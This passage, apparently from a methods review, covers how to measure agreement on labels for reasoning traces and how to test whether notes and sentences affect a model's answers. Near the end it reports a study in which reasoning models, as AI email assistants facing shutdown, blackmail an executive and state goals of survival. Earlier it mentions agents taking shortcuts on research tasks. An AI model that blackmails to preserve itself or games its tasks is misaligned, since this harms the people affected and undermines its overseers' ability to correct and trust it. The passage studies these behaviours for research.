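$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses the label. Each uses it on 32% of the notes, so by chance both would say yes on 0.32 × 0.32 of them and no on 0.68 × 0.68. That gives

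$$p_e = 0.32^2 + 0.68^2 \approx 0.565, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.565}{1 - 0.565} \approx 0.72$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The coders achieved about 72% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Correcting for chance matters most for rare labels. Suppose the coders had again disagreed on 48 notes, but each had applied the label to only 32 notes, 8 of them the same. Raw agreement would still be 88%, so reporting it alone would hide the difference. Chance agreement would be 85%, and kappa would fall to about 0.18.

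Kappa does not change the 56% from the previous section. In that calculation, a backward-solving process ran on 72 of the first coder's 128 labelled notes, and kappa uses no information about the process. If the second coder had matched the first on every note, kappa would be 1 and the figure would still be 56%. Keeping only the 104 notes that both coders labelled could raise or lower the figure. It would rise to 69% (72 of 104) if the process ran on none of the 24 discarded notes, and fall to 46% (48 of 104) if it ran on all of them.

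### When the coders are models

Few teams can pay people to read tens of thousands of traces, so the second coder is often another model. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *RSI-Forge*, using records of agents that spend several sessions trying to improve a solution to a research task. Claude Opus 5 drew up a list of ten practices from 24 session records, including "compare with error bars" and "select by development score alone". The team froze the list, had Claude apply it to all the available records, and discarded any label that lacked a matching quotation. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6-sol then applied the same list to 30 sessions from each of the four agents. Their kappa with the first coder was 0.73, very close to the value in the invented example.

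The coders agreed more closely on the contrast between agents than on the rates. The first coder, Claude Opus 5, was also one of the agents. It found exploration (testing whether a change really helps) in 97% of its own sessions and 30% of those by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, while the other coders found it in 93% and 13%. It found shortcuts in 3% of its own sessions and 80% of Haiku's, while the others found them in 0% and 63%. Because the first coder was grading its own sessions, it is reassuring that coders from other companies saw the same contrast. But the 30% figure for Haiku should be quoted with caution, because the other coders' figure was less than half as high.

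Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked these labels. They also note that a quotation makes a decision traceable but doesn't prove that the coder interpreted it correctly or that the agent did what it wrote. Their most useful check requires no interpretation. It uses 139 sessions with logs that included both a score and its standard error, a measure of how much the score might vary by chance. Of the improvements that Haiku accepted, 73% were smaller than the standard error, compared with 44% for Opus. The two agents rank in the same order in the logs as in the labels, although this doesn't validate individual labels.

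Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately, because the models have learned from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. If every coder model answered yes for any note containing "backwards", kappa would be close to 1 even though the models were agreeing only on the presence of a word. Tamme and colleagues make a similar point about asking one model repeatedly, since every run comes from the same training.

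In their study, eight models labeled 13,166 passages from 668 workplace interviews. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that gives partial credit when two coders assign overlapping sets of labels. A model using its own codebook agreed with itself at between 0.76 and 0.92, while different models sharing one codebook agreed at about 0.69. So a model's consistency with itself is a poor guide to how another model would label the same passages. Four models from Anthropic agreed with one another only slightly more than four from other companies did (0.71 against 0.68), but this comparison doesn't measure how many mistakes all eight had in common. The study also used interviews rather than reasoning traces and had no human coding for comparison.

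A sample coded by people would help, particularly if it included notes that describe backward solving in unusual words and notes that use the usual words for something else. But people can share a blind spot too, and even perfect agreement between people and the models would support only the first of the five claims, reliable description.

### Another codebook, equally reasonable

High agreement on one codebook doesn't show what results a different one would have given. In the interview study, each of the eight models also wrote its own codebooks from the same 15 interviews on each of six themes. GPT-4.1's codebooks averaged 15 categories and DeepSeek's averaged 25. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished five topics, including working hours and time for recovery, while GPT-4.1 distinguished three. Neither is wrong, but a researcher who wanted to know how often people mentioned recovery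 could get that directly only from Claude's codebook.

Tamme and colleagues turned this comparison into an eight-step audit. The researcher fixes the text and the units, shows several models the same sample, and collects a codebook from each. Every model then codes all the text several times, with both its own codebook and a shared one. Finally, the researcher compares the categories, the agreement and the spread of labels, and checks whether the differences would change the conclusions. The same procedure would work for technique notes.

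In the agent study, the measured rate of shortcuts in Claude Opus 5's sessions differed greatly between two sets of categories. Opus applied the list of ten practices and also grouped practices without any list, which produced 62 families. Shortcuts appeared in 46% of its own sessions under the 62 families, but in 3% under the list of ten, which was applied to a smaller sample. The 62 families included 14 kinds of shortcut, some of them within the rules of the task, while the list had only one. Haiku's figures were similar under both schemes (82% and 80%), and Opus took fewer shortcuts than Haiku under either.

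What counts as "backtracking" depends just as much on the definition. The prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* counts a step only if the model abandons a failed line of reasoning and turns to an alternative. Lee and colleagues define the category by sentence openings such as "wait" and "wait no". They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,294 of these passages in context, and it judged that 85.4% only re-checked one calculation or fact and 1.6% abandoned the current strategy. Two papers using these definitions could therefore label almost entirely different passages in the same traces as "backtracking".

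Whether "work backwards" counts as backward or forward chaining depends on the definition. Gandhi and colleagues define backward chaining as working from an outcome back to the starting input, which is what we do when we start from 11 and undo the steps in Mia's number puzzle. But Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, define it as working from a goal back to its prerequisites, and forward chaining as reasoning from known facts towards a goal. In Mia's puzzle, the 11 is a known fact and her number is the goal, so undoing her steps is forward chaining by their definition. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which translates its own labels into these terms, likewise equates backward chaining with breaking a goal into parts. All of these definitions are sensible, and coders could apply any of them with a high kappa, but a researcher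 who then looked inside the model for "backward chaining" would be looking for different things depending on the definition used.

### Useful categories without a mechanism

Categories can still be useful when nobody knows what mechanisms lie behind them, and Li and colleagues make the best case for this. They compiled 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as verification, backtracking, self-awareness and causal organisation, and looked for them in 192,000 traces from 18 models and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. They did this partly because researchers tend to study what is easy to count. Of 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models, 46% examined step-by-step organisation and only 9% examined backward chaining.

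Li and colleagues recorded which elements appeared and in what order. In successful traces about dilemmas, for example, the model first identified the competing positions, then proposed resolutions, and then worked out the consequences of each. They used such patterns to write prompts instructing models to follow the same order. For the strongest models, accuracy rose by 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems as a whole and by 18.8 points on dilemmas.

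Weaker models got worse, so a pattern that goes with success in one model's traces is evidently not good advice for every model. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think*, which covers an earlier version of the study with 17 models, reports that Qwen3-14B and several others clearly improved, while DeepScaleR-1.5B and an 8-billion-parameter Hermes model had double-digit relative losses on average and lost up to 70% of their accuracy on some well-defined tasks.

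This supports the claim about prediction, one of the five. Certain sequences of labels went with correct answers, and the prompts make it less likely that the sequences were only a by-product of strong models or easy problems. But the prediction has limits, since wrong answers were harder to spot in the models' traces, which stayed coherent, than in the human traces, which lost coherence.

The results also give some support to the claim of use, because text that named these elements changed what the models did. But the researchers wrote that text, and a model might not respond the same way to its own notes. To credit the gain to these particular elements, one would also want a comparison with guidance of the same length that put the elements in a different order.

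The study doesn't establish the last two claims, an internal correlate and a mechanism. Li and colleagues organised their elements by Marr's levels and explicitly set aside the level of implementation. A model told to identify the competing positions first might do so through the process the label suggests, or it might reproduce the form of well-organised answers from its training. According to The Decoder, it remains unclear whether the guidance brings out unused abilities or mainly improves the retrieval of learned patterns, though someone who only wants better answers may not need to know.

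## Testing whether the model uses the notes it is given

Even perfectly reliable labels don't show that the model uses the notes, because the notes might have no effect once it starts solving. Researchers can test whether they do on closed models too, since they control the input.

### Whether the solution shows the technique

The easiest check is to read the solution and see whether the technique appears in it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, ran a check of this kind on optimisation problems such as scheduling and routing. They compiled OptTips, a collection of 50 expert techniques, and wrote 561 tasks, each designed to suit one technique. Eleven models wrote code for every task, giving 6,171 model-task pairs. Another model, acting as judge, found the designated technique or an equivalent in 46.3% of the pairs, a different technique in 24.6% and no technique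 in 21.3%. It marked the other 7.8% as inapplicable or impossible to assess.

The 11 models never saw the name of the designated technique, so the 46.3% is a baseline for how often solutions match the technique without a note. If a researcher added a note naming the technique to every task and found it in 50% of the solutions, the notes might account for a few solutions in a hundred, or none. A researcher who didn't know the baseline could conclude that the models had followed half the notes.

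The baseline also varies greatly between techniques. The judge found the designated technique in 94.5% of programs when it was the use of auxiliary variables, and in none when it was Lagrangian relaxation, which moves a constraint into the objective and penalizes violations. A note recommending auxiliary variables could hardly raise that rate, so a match would be almost no evidence that the model used the note. But if a note recommended Lagrangian relaxation, even a few matches would be hard to explain without the note.

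The judge may also have credited too many programs with the designated technique, because it saw a reference solution that used it. Its labels were also broad. On one task, it gave the label for the designated technique both to Kimi K2.6's program, which used cumulative auxiliary variables, and to Qwen 3.5 122B's, which wrote the constraints directly.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, tried to request techniques that a model was unlikely to use anyway. They collected human solutions to competition maths problems, listed the techniques, and dropped any that GPT-OSS-120B had used in its own first attempt. That left 445 requests across 237 problems. A model met a request only if its proof was correct and the requested technique mattered to the argument. This is a much better test than looking for any match. But a technique that GPT-OSS-120B avoided could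 still be another model's first choice, so each model also needs its own baseline.

Even a match above the baseline doesn't show that the model's own note caused the solution, because the problem statement may have led to both. To test whether it did, the researcher has to keep the problem the same and change the note.

### Ways to change a note

Suppose the model's note for Mia's problem, under the heading "Technique note", was "Start from 11 and undo each operation in reverse order". The table lists eight changes a researcher could make.

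| Change | What the model sees instead | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the note | Nothing, not even the heading | The total effect of the note |
| Leave an empty slot | The heading alone | The effect of the heading |
| Fill it with symbols | "\*\*\* ... ###", at the same length | The effect of extra length |
| Insert an irrelevant note | "Art can express many emotions." | The effect of readable text without guidance |
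| Corrupt key terms | "Start from 11 and XXXX each operation in XXXX order." | Dependence on particular words |
| Paraphrase | "Take the last value and reverse every step, latest first." | Dependence on wording rather than meaning |
| Exchange for a note of the same category | "Begin with the final price and take off each charge, last one first." | The effect of the note's specifics |
| Exchange for a note of another category | "Call the unknown x and write an equation." | The effect of the category, compared with the row above |

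The simplest change to test is removing the notes altogether. *Distribution-Aware Programming* (Koganti, Mishra et al., 2026) describes a system that studies sample problems, extracts hints about their structure and writes a specialised program to solve similar ones. On a scale where 1 is optimal, the full system scored an average of 0.040 higher than a version without the hint stage across seven groups of problems, and 0.203 higher on one group. But the version without hints also lost the analysis that produced them, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of a hint's content from the benefit of doing the analysis.

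Meaningless filler alone helped Claude Opus 4.5, so a gain from adding a note may not mean the model used what the note said. Comparing the note with an empty slot and a row of symbols helps explain the gain. If symbols of the same length help as much as a note about a technique, the technique may have contributed nothing.

An irrelevant note can distract the model, so if the score falls when one replaces the original note, the original may have helped or the replacement may have hurt. Comparing both scores with the model's score when it has no note shows which.

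If corrupting a note doesn't change the model's solution, the result is hard to interpret. A reader could probably guess the missing words in the corrupted note above, and so could a model. A stronger test would replace them with a wrong instruction, such as "repeat each operation in the original order". A model that followed this would compute 22, 28 and 14 from 11, and its solution would clearly show the error.

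If the model uses the meaning of the note, paraphrasing it should not change the solve rate. A fall would suggest that the model depended on particular words, provided that coders still gave the paraphrase the same label.

The last two exchanges test the category itself by comparing a replacement note from the same category with one from another category. The two replacements should be similar in length and detail, and neither should contain numbers that happen to help. Even a clear result would not show how the model came to write a note, since the researcher could run the same test with notes written by a person. It also would not identify the internal steps through which the note has its effect. Identifying those steps requires intervening on activations.

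### Agents that reuse their own experience

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, made several of these changes to agents' stored experience. They call an agent "faithful" if its behaviour depends on the experience in its input. They distinguish raw experience (a step-by-step record of an earlier successful attempt) from condensed experience (lessons drawn from earlier successes and failures). The lessons are notes in the sense used here.

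The tests covered four systems, 13 models and nine sets of tasks, including factual questions, maths, web shopping and simulated household chores. ExpeL gathers its experience in advance and gives the agent both records and lessons. Dynamic Cheatsheet also supplies both but updates its memory after each task, and G-Memory does the same for teams of agents. ReasoningBank updates its memory too, but supplies only lessons.

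Zhao and colleagues altered the raw records by deleting the content but leaving the heading, shuffling the steps, or substituting records from unrelated tasks. They altered the lessons by leaving an empty slot, corrupting key terms, or inserting irrelevant statements or meaningless symbols. They also ran the agents with each kind of experience removed entirely.

Changing the raw records usually lowered performance sharply. On the household chores, replacing G-Memory's reference examples with unrelated records lowered its score with Qwen3-235B-A22B from 78.4% to 47.8%, while replacing its lessons with symbols lowered it only to 77.6%. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in records of the agents' own attempts lowered the score from 75.4% to 47.0%.

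So the agents responded to the records. But we can't judge from the size of these drops how much the original records helped, because the replacements could mislead the agents. In one example of an irrelevant record, the question is where Clara Novello's father was born, but the agent in the record looks up two mathematicians and answers "yes". An agent that imitated this could do worse than one with no example.

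When the input contains both records and lessons, the model might rely on the records and neglect the lessons. ReasoningBank provides a cleaner test because it has no records. Zhao and colleagues ran it on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, in four groups: shopping, content management, Reddit and maps. When they removed the lessons, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in all four groups. When they instead corrupted the lessons or replaced them with irrelevant statements or symbols, its success rates barely fell and sometimes rose. These replacements also had only small or inconsistent effects on two Qwen3 models and Gemini 3 Pro.

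They conclude that the agents benefited from having lessons without relying on their content, perhaps because the presence or style of a block of text was enough. This is a problem for anyone who categorizes notes by content, because a category could be reliable, and the notes could raise the success rate, even if the content that defines the category made little difference.

The result repeats across models and websites, which makes a large effect from the notes' content unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. The Reddit group has 106 tasks. If an agent succeeds on about half of them, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, so the tests could easily miss an effect of 3 or 4 points.

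The published example of corruption is also mild. The original lesson recommends refining a search with contextual qualifiers, roles or relationships. The corrupted version replaces a few words with placeholders such as "CORRUPTED_746", but the recommendation remains readable, so an agent that used the lesson could still follow it. The irrelevant statements and symbols are stronger evidence because they contain no advice to follow.

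### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak effect of lessons. The first is that many lessons are too vague or don't fit the task. They examined cases in which an agent succeeded without lessons but failed with lessons from ReasoningBank. In some, the lessons distracted the agent from its goal. In others, the agent relied on outdated assumptions about the website or jumped to a conclusion. For the two Qwen3 models, distraction accounted for between 61% and 87% of these failures, depending on the website. Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures were more evenly split among the three causes, and half of those on maps came from premature conclusions.

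One task asked how much money a customer should expect back from a cancelled order, including shipping. With lessons in its input, the agent wrote that one of them was not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. It answered from the list of orders and failed. Without lessons, it opened the order, found the item price and the shipping charge, and succeeded. On another task, an agent with lessons found no Anker chargers in its first search results, cited a lesson about incomplete results, and told the user that there were none. The agent without lessons ran the search properly and listed several.

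These cases fit poorly with the idea that agents ignore lessons, because the agents appear to have failed by following them. Some of the failures may be due to chance differences between runs, and an agent can mention a lesson without being influenced by it. But if following lessons did cause these failures, success rates could be similar because the content of lessons helps on some tasks and hurts on others, so that agents use the lessons without benefiting overall.

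The second explanation is that models give too little weight to lessons when processing the input. To test this, they divided ExpeL's input into four segments: the system instruction, the lessons, the raw records and the record of the current task. They measured each segment's influence with a formula for attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{h,\ell} = A_{h,\ell}^{\top} \odot \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{h,\ell}}\right|$$

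Here $A_{h,\ell}$ is the head's table of attention weights. $L$ is the loss, which rises as the model assigns less probability to the output being studied. The derivative measures how fast the loss changes when one attention weight changes slightly. The vertical bars remove the sign, $\top$ swaps the table's rows and columns, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If a weight is 0.1 and the loss changes at a rate of 2, the entry is 0.2. A token therefore gets a high score when the head attends to it and the output is sensitive to that attention.

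To score a segment $s$, they average over its tokens:

$$\mathrm{IG}^{(s)}_{h,\ell} = \frac{1}{|T_s|}\sum_{i \in T_s}\sum_{j \in Y}\mathrm{IG}_{h,\ell}[i,j]$$

$T_s$ is the set of tokens in the segment, $|T_s|$ is their number, and $Y$ is the set of output tokens. The scores are then combined across heads and layers.

They call this *integrated gradients*. That name usually refers to a method that adds up gradients (rates of change) along a path from a neutral input to the real one, but this formula has no path. To save memory on long inputs, they replaced the formula with a simpler measure, the size of the loss's gradient at each token's embedding (the vector the token has when it enters the model). They justify the replacement by citing earlier work that found a strong correlation between the two measures.

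On the household chores, the lessons had low scores in every layer of Qwen3-32B, whether they were intact, corrupted or irrelevant. Raw records had moderate scores, and the record of the current task scored highest in the later layers. Four smaller Qwen3 models gave similar results. Oddly, in the early and middle layers, an empty slot scored higher than the lessons it replaced, but its score then faded.

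This only partly supports the second explanation, because the scores describe the input just before the agent's final action. A lesson could have decided the first action and then influenced later ones through the record of the current task. On Mia's problem, a note might lead the model to write "22" and then "16", and the final "8" would depend mainly on the written 16. The note's score at the "8" could then be low even though the note had determined the method. Averaging over tokens also lowers the score of a long lesson whose effect comes from one or two words.

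The third explanation is that some tasks don't need stored experience, because the model already knows enough to answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this with ExpeL on 100 questions each from 2WikiMultiHopQA and Musique, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Experience in the input | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B | Musique, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | Musique, Qwen3-14B |
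|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Records: empty slot | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
| Records: shuffled | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Records: irrelevant | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Lessons: empty slot | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Lessons: corrupted | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Lessons: irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
| Lessons: symbols | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

Even the raw records made little difference here. With only 100 questions, differences of 5 points in either direction could easily be due to chance. The results fit the third explanation, but they don't show that the model would also ignore the same lessons on a task where it needed them.

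### When the score stays the same

If a model would solve a problem anyway, a researcher can't tell from its success rate whether it used a note. The best test problems are ones that the model solves only some of the time without a note, and on which the technique in the note could plausibly help. Researchers need a separate run to choose these problems, because picking the ones on which the note happened to help would exaggerate its effect.

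Even on problems suited to a technique, a program can use a different method and score just as well. In the OptTips tasks designed for splitting a problem into independent blocks, models gave the correct answer 93.9% of the time, although the judge never found that technique in their code. On another task, Gemini modelled production choices directly, while the expert solution reformulated the problem using resource prices. Both reached the same answer, in 16.18 and 16.27 seconds including preparation, so neither the answer nor the running time would have shown which technique a program used.

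Petrov and colleagues showed that instructions can produce such a change. They asked 11 models for proofs with heavier computation. The median shift in the rating of computational ease was 181 points towards heavier proofs. By their formula, a judge would find the original style lighter in about 61% of comparisons. The median change in accuracy was only 0.5 points. Asking for conceptually harder proofs produced a larger shift in style and a median fall in accuracy of 1.1 points. Some models lost much more accuracy, so the effect needs checking for each model separately.

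An unchanged total can also hide changes in individual answers. In the table above, Qwen3-32B scored 62 on 2WikiMultiHopQA with the original lessons and 64 with symbols. Either only two answers changed, both from wrong to correct, or more did; for example, 11 could have become correct and 9 wrong. Researchers can easily report both counts, and running the original condition twice shows how many answers change by chance. For agents, researchers can also compare the first action, the pages visited or the number of steps.

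### Five names for one effect

The opposite mistake is to attribute results to several techniques when one would explain them. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compared eight ways of prompting models on about 4,300 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets. Its first comparison used eight models with no built-in reasoning step switched on.

Five of the prompts were reasoning triggers, which got the model to work through the question before answering. One used "think step by step", and two added a role or a call for inductive reasoning. The fourth had the model gather information and devise a plan, and the fifth had it write related example questions first. All five raised accuracy by 3.92 to 4.69 percentage points compared with asking for the answer directly, and the differences among them were not statistically significant.

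The simplest explanation of the similar gains is that all five prompts made the model write out some working, which helped by about four points however the prompt described it. On four other models, which already reasoned before answering, none of the five prompts changed accuracy by more than 0.51 points, as we would expect if the prompts and the built-in reasoning provided much the same benefit. A coder reading the outputs could still easily sort them into five categories, such as "planning" and "analogy".

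Equal averages don't prove the mechanism is the same. The prompt with example questions did best on four datasets and the planning prompt on three, though some of that variation is probably chance. A better test would compare which wrong answers each prompt corrected. If the planning and analogy prompts corrected largely the same ones, there would be more reason to merge their categories.

Preet and colleagues also found that extra text alone didn't raise the average score in their tests. On the first eight models, repeating the question lowered it by 1.15 points, and having the model write a background document lowered it by 1.09. Filler helped Claude Opus 4.5, but these results suggest that a researcher can't assume the same benefit in another model and subtract it.

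How software extracts the answer from a model's output can affect measured accuracy more than the prompt does. The prompt with example questions leads a model to write several answers, one for each example and one for the real question. Preet and colleagues scored the last answer. Scoring the first would have changed that prompt's measured accuracy by more than 30 points, many times its actual advantage. A comparison of notes could be distorted in the same way if one category of note led the model to write more intermediate answers.

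### Splitting the gain from a note

Suppose a researcher runs the invented example of 400 problems under five conditions and gets these solve rates.

| Note in the input | Solve rate | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | |
| Meaningless filler | 56% | 6 points: presence of text |
| Note of another category | 57% | 1 point: any technique |
| Another note of the same category | 58% | 1 point: category |
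| Original note | 62% | 4 points: specifics |

The gain from the first row to the last is 12 points, but only 1 point comes from matching the category. Half of the gain appears with filler, and another 4 points depend on something particular to the original note, perhaps a mention of the right intermediate value or a better fit to the problem. Comparing only the first and last rows would therefore overstate how much the model benefits from its techniques.

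Other filler or replacement notes could give a different split, because each step is a difference between particular conditions. A replacement note about prices might hurt the model's performance on a problem about distances, even if the original and replacement notes both include the advice to work backwards. Some of the 4 points attributed to specifics would then reflect that harm. Testing paraphrases of the original note, and general notes without details from any problem, would help to check this.

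The category effect is also far too small to establish with 400 problems per condition. If the researcher used a separate set of 400 problems for each, the standard error of the difference between 57% and 58% would be

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{400} + \frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{400}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval for the category effect would run from about −6 to +8 points. The total gain of 12 points would be clear, at more than three standard errors. The 6 points for presence would fall slightly short of the usual threshold of about two standard errors, and the 4 points for specifics would be well short of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point effect, the researcher would need about 38,000 problems in each condition.

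A paired design is much more efficient. The researcher gives the model the same problems under every condition and looks only at those where the outcome changes. Suppose switching from a note of another category to one of the same category changes the outcome on 40 of the 400 problems, with 22 newly solved and 18 newly failed. The gain is still 4 problems, or 1 point, but its standard error falls to about 1.6 points because the other 360 problems add no noise. ReasonLab shows the advantage with real data. The 95% ranges for direct prompting and "think step by step" overlap (48.3% ± 4.2 and 52.7% ± 4.5), but "think step by step" did better in 59 of 80 matched pairs of model and dataset, which leaves little doubt about the difference.

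Detecting a 1-point effect would require about 7,800 problems, even with pairing, if outcomes still changed on a tenth of them. Running the same 400 problems several times would reduce noise from the model's random choice of tokens, but it wouldn't show whether the effect held for other problems.

A claim about "work backwards" has less data behind it, because only 128 of the original notes have that label. For those problems, the solution method may be more informative than the solve rate. Suppose that 90 of the 128 solutions start from the final result when the model sees another "work backwards" note, and 50 do when it sees a note of another category. That difference of 31 percentage points is about five times its standard error, even without pairing. It would be good evidence that the model uses this category of note, even if it solved almost the same number of problems either way. Paraphrases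 that avoid words like "backwards" and "undo" would then show whether the effect depended on the advice or on those words.

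## Testing which steps of a reasoning trace affect the answer

A researcher can swap a note and leave the rest of the input alone, because the note is complete before the model starts its solution. A reasoning trace is harder to test because the model writes it while solving the problem, and each sentence depends on earlier ones. Suppose the model writes "So 2x + 6 = 22" and then "So 2x = 16" on Mia's problem. If a researcher deletes only the first sentence, the model can still read 16 in the second. If the researcher deletes both and lets the model continue, it may write the same equation again. If the researcher inserts a made-up sentence, it might be one the model would never have written at that point, so the model's reaction may reveal little about how it uses its own sentences.

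### Cutting the trace short

One early method was to stop the model partway through a reasoning trace and make it answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this after each sentence of a trace. They added the words "Therefore, the final answer is", collected 100 answers, and measured how much the answers changed from one sentence to the next.

The method tends to credit the sentence that completes a calculation. On Mia's problem, the model might answer wrongly at every point until it writes "2x = 16", and correctly from then on. That line would get all the credit, even if an earlier sentence, "Wait, she halves it too", had made the model almost certain to write it.

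### Resampling from a sentence

The alternative is to let the model finish the trace itself. The researcher generates 100 continuations starting just after a sentence and another 100 starting just before it, so the model has to write a replacement. Because the model writes all the text, none of it is unlike its usual writing.

Quite often the new sentence means the same as the old one, and such continuations reveal little about what happens without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the continuations in which the new sentence differed in meaning, as measured by a small model that turns sentences into vectors. They defined the sentence's importance as

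$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big] = \sum_a p'(a)\,\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ is its replacement, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". $A$ and $A'$ are the final answers with and without the original sentence, and $p(a)$ and $p'(a)$ are the corresponding shares of continuations that end in answer $a$. The measure, called KL divergence, is 0 when the two answer distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

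Take some invented numbers for "Wait, she halves it too". With that sentence in place, 90% of continuations answer 8 and 10% answer 2.5, the solution to 2x + 6 = 11. When the model writes something different there, it often notices the halving later, so 60% still answer 8 and 40% answer 2.5. Then

$$\text{importance} = 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx -0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31$$

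Suppose that half of all the replacement sentences had been paraphrases, such as "But then she takes half", that led to 8 as often as the original did. Without the filter, 75% of the continuations would end in 8, and the importance would be only 0.09. But the filter leaves fewer replacements to estimate from, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten differ in meaning.

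As with notes, the test works only on problems that the model solves some of the time. If the model always answers 8, every sentence has an importance of zero. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so their results apply to problems near the limit of its ability.

Resampling also takes many continuations. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) uses ten per sentence to track how the likelihood of a model's eventual behaviour changes as it writes. In one example, the paper puts the chance that the model will comply with a request at 70% when the trace opens with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% when it opens with "Alright, so I need to". It presents this as a large effect of a trivial difference in wording. But with ten continuations each, the model complied in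 7 cases and 4 cases, and chance alone could easily produce that gap.

### Blocking attention to a sentence

With access to a model's internals, a researcher can leave the trace intact and stop every later token from attending to one sentence, in all layers and heads. The researcher then measures how much this changes the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens that follow. Averaging these changes over a later sentence's tokens estimates how much that sentence depends directly on the blocked one.

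On Mia's problem, blocking "2x + 6 = 22" should make "2x = 16" less likely. It might barely affect the final "x = 8", because the model can still read the 16. Resampling "2x + 6 = 22" would include its indirect effect on the answer through "2x = 16", because the model rewrites everything after the resampled sentence.

A model never encounters such gaps in ordinary use, so the gaps themselves might make it behave oddly. To check, Bogdan and colleagues compared the links found by blocking with those found by resampling. The two correlated positively in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlation is still too weak to justify relying on a link that only one method finds.

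### Whether importance depends on the category

Bogdan and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace, which averaged 144 sentences each. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories, such as fact retrieval, active computation, plan generation and uncertainty management, which includes backtracking.

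The ranking of categories depended on the method. Active computation looked most important when the model was forced to answer, but under resampling, plan generation and uncertainty management scored higher than computation or fact retrieval. The resampling pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems.

One trace shows how the methods can disagree. The model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first worked towards 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. Forced answers did not reveal this turning point, because the model had not yet done the conversion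 at sentence 13. Blocking attention linked the model's early decision to recheck "20 bits" with a much later sentence identifying the conflict with 19.

The ranking is tentative because the sentences come from only ten problems. When the model resampled a computation, it usually wrote much the same thing, so fewer continuations passed the filter and the scores for that category are less certain. Attention patterns also differed from the ranking. Some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and they tend to attend more to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks. But self-checks had low importance under resampling, so heavy attention to a sentence is not good evidence that it changes the answer.

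Even so, this is better evidence for the claim of use than a count of labels, because the measurement involves changing the sentence, and the category helps to predict how much the sentence affects the answer. The result doesn't show that a planning process inside the model produced the sentences labelled as plans.

A category can also predict an answer almost perfectly while barely affecting it. In a study of how a model judges job applicants, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time, but it had a tiny effect on the answer because the earlier text had already largely determined it.

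### When the model puts the sentence back

That study is from *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), which also addresses a weakness in the resampling method. A model may replace a sentence and then return to the original idea three sentences later. The idea would still be in the trace, so the sentence would look less important than it is.

They therefore resampled repeatedly, each time from wherever the idea had reappeared, until it stopped reappearing. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's *resilience*. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which nothing similar to the removed sentence appeared anywhere.

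They tested this on a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Under the original measure, all the categories seemed about equally important. Under the stricter measure, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important, while statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. The models dropped those statements after only one to four rounds.

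The low scores are evidence against the idea that the models blackmailed the executive in order to survive, which someone might have concluded from sorting the sentences alone. They don't rule it out, because the emails about the shutdown stayed in the prompt, and a model could respond to the threat without writing that it wanted to survive. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that the text may not match what happens inside the model.

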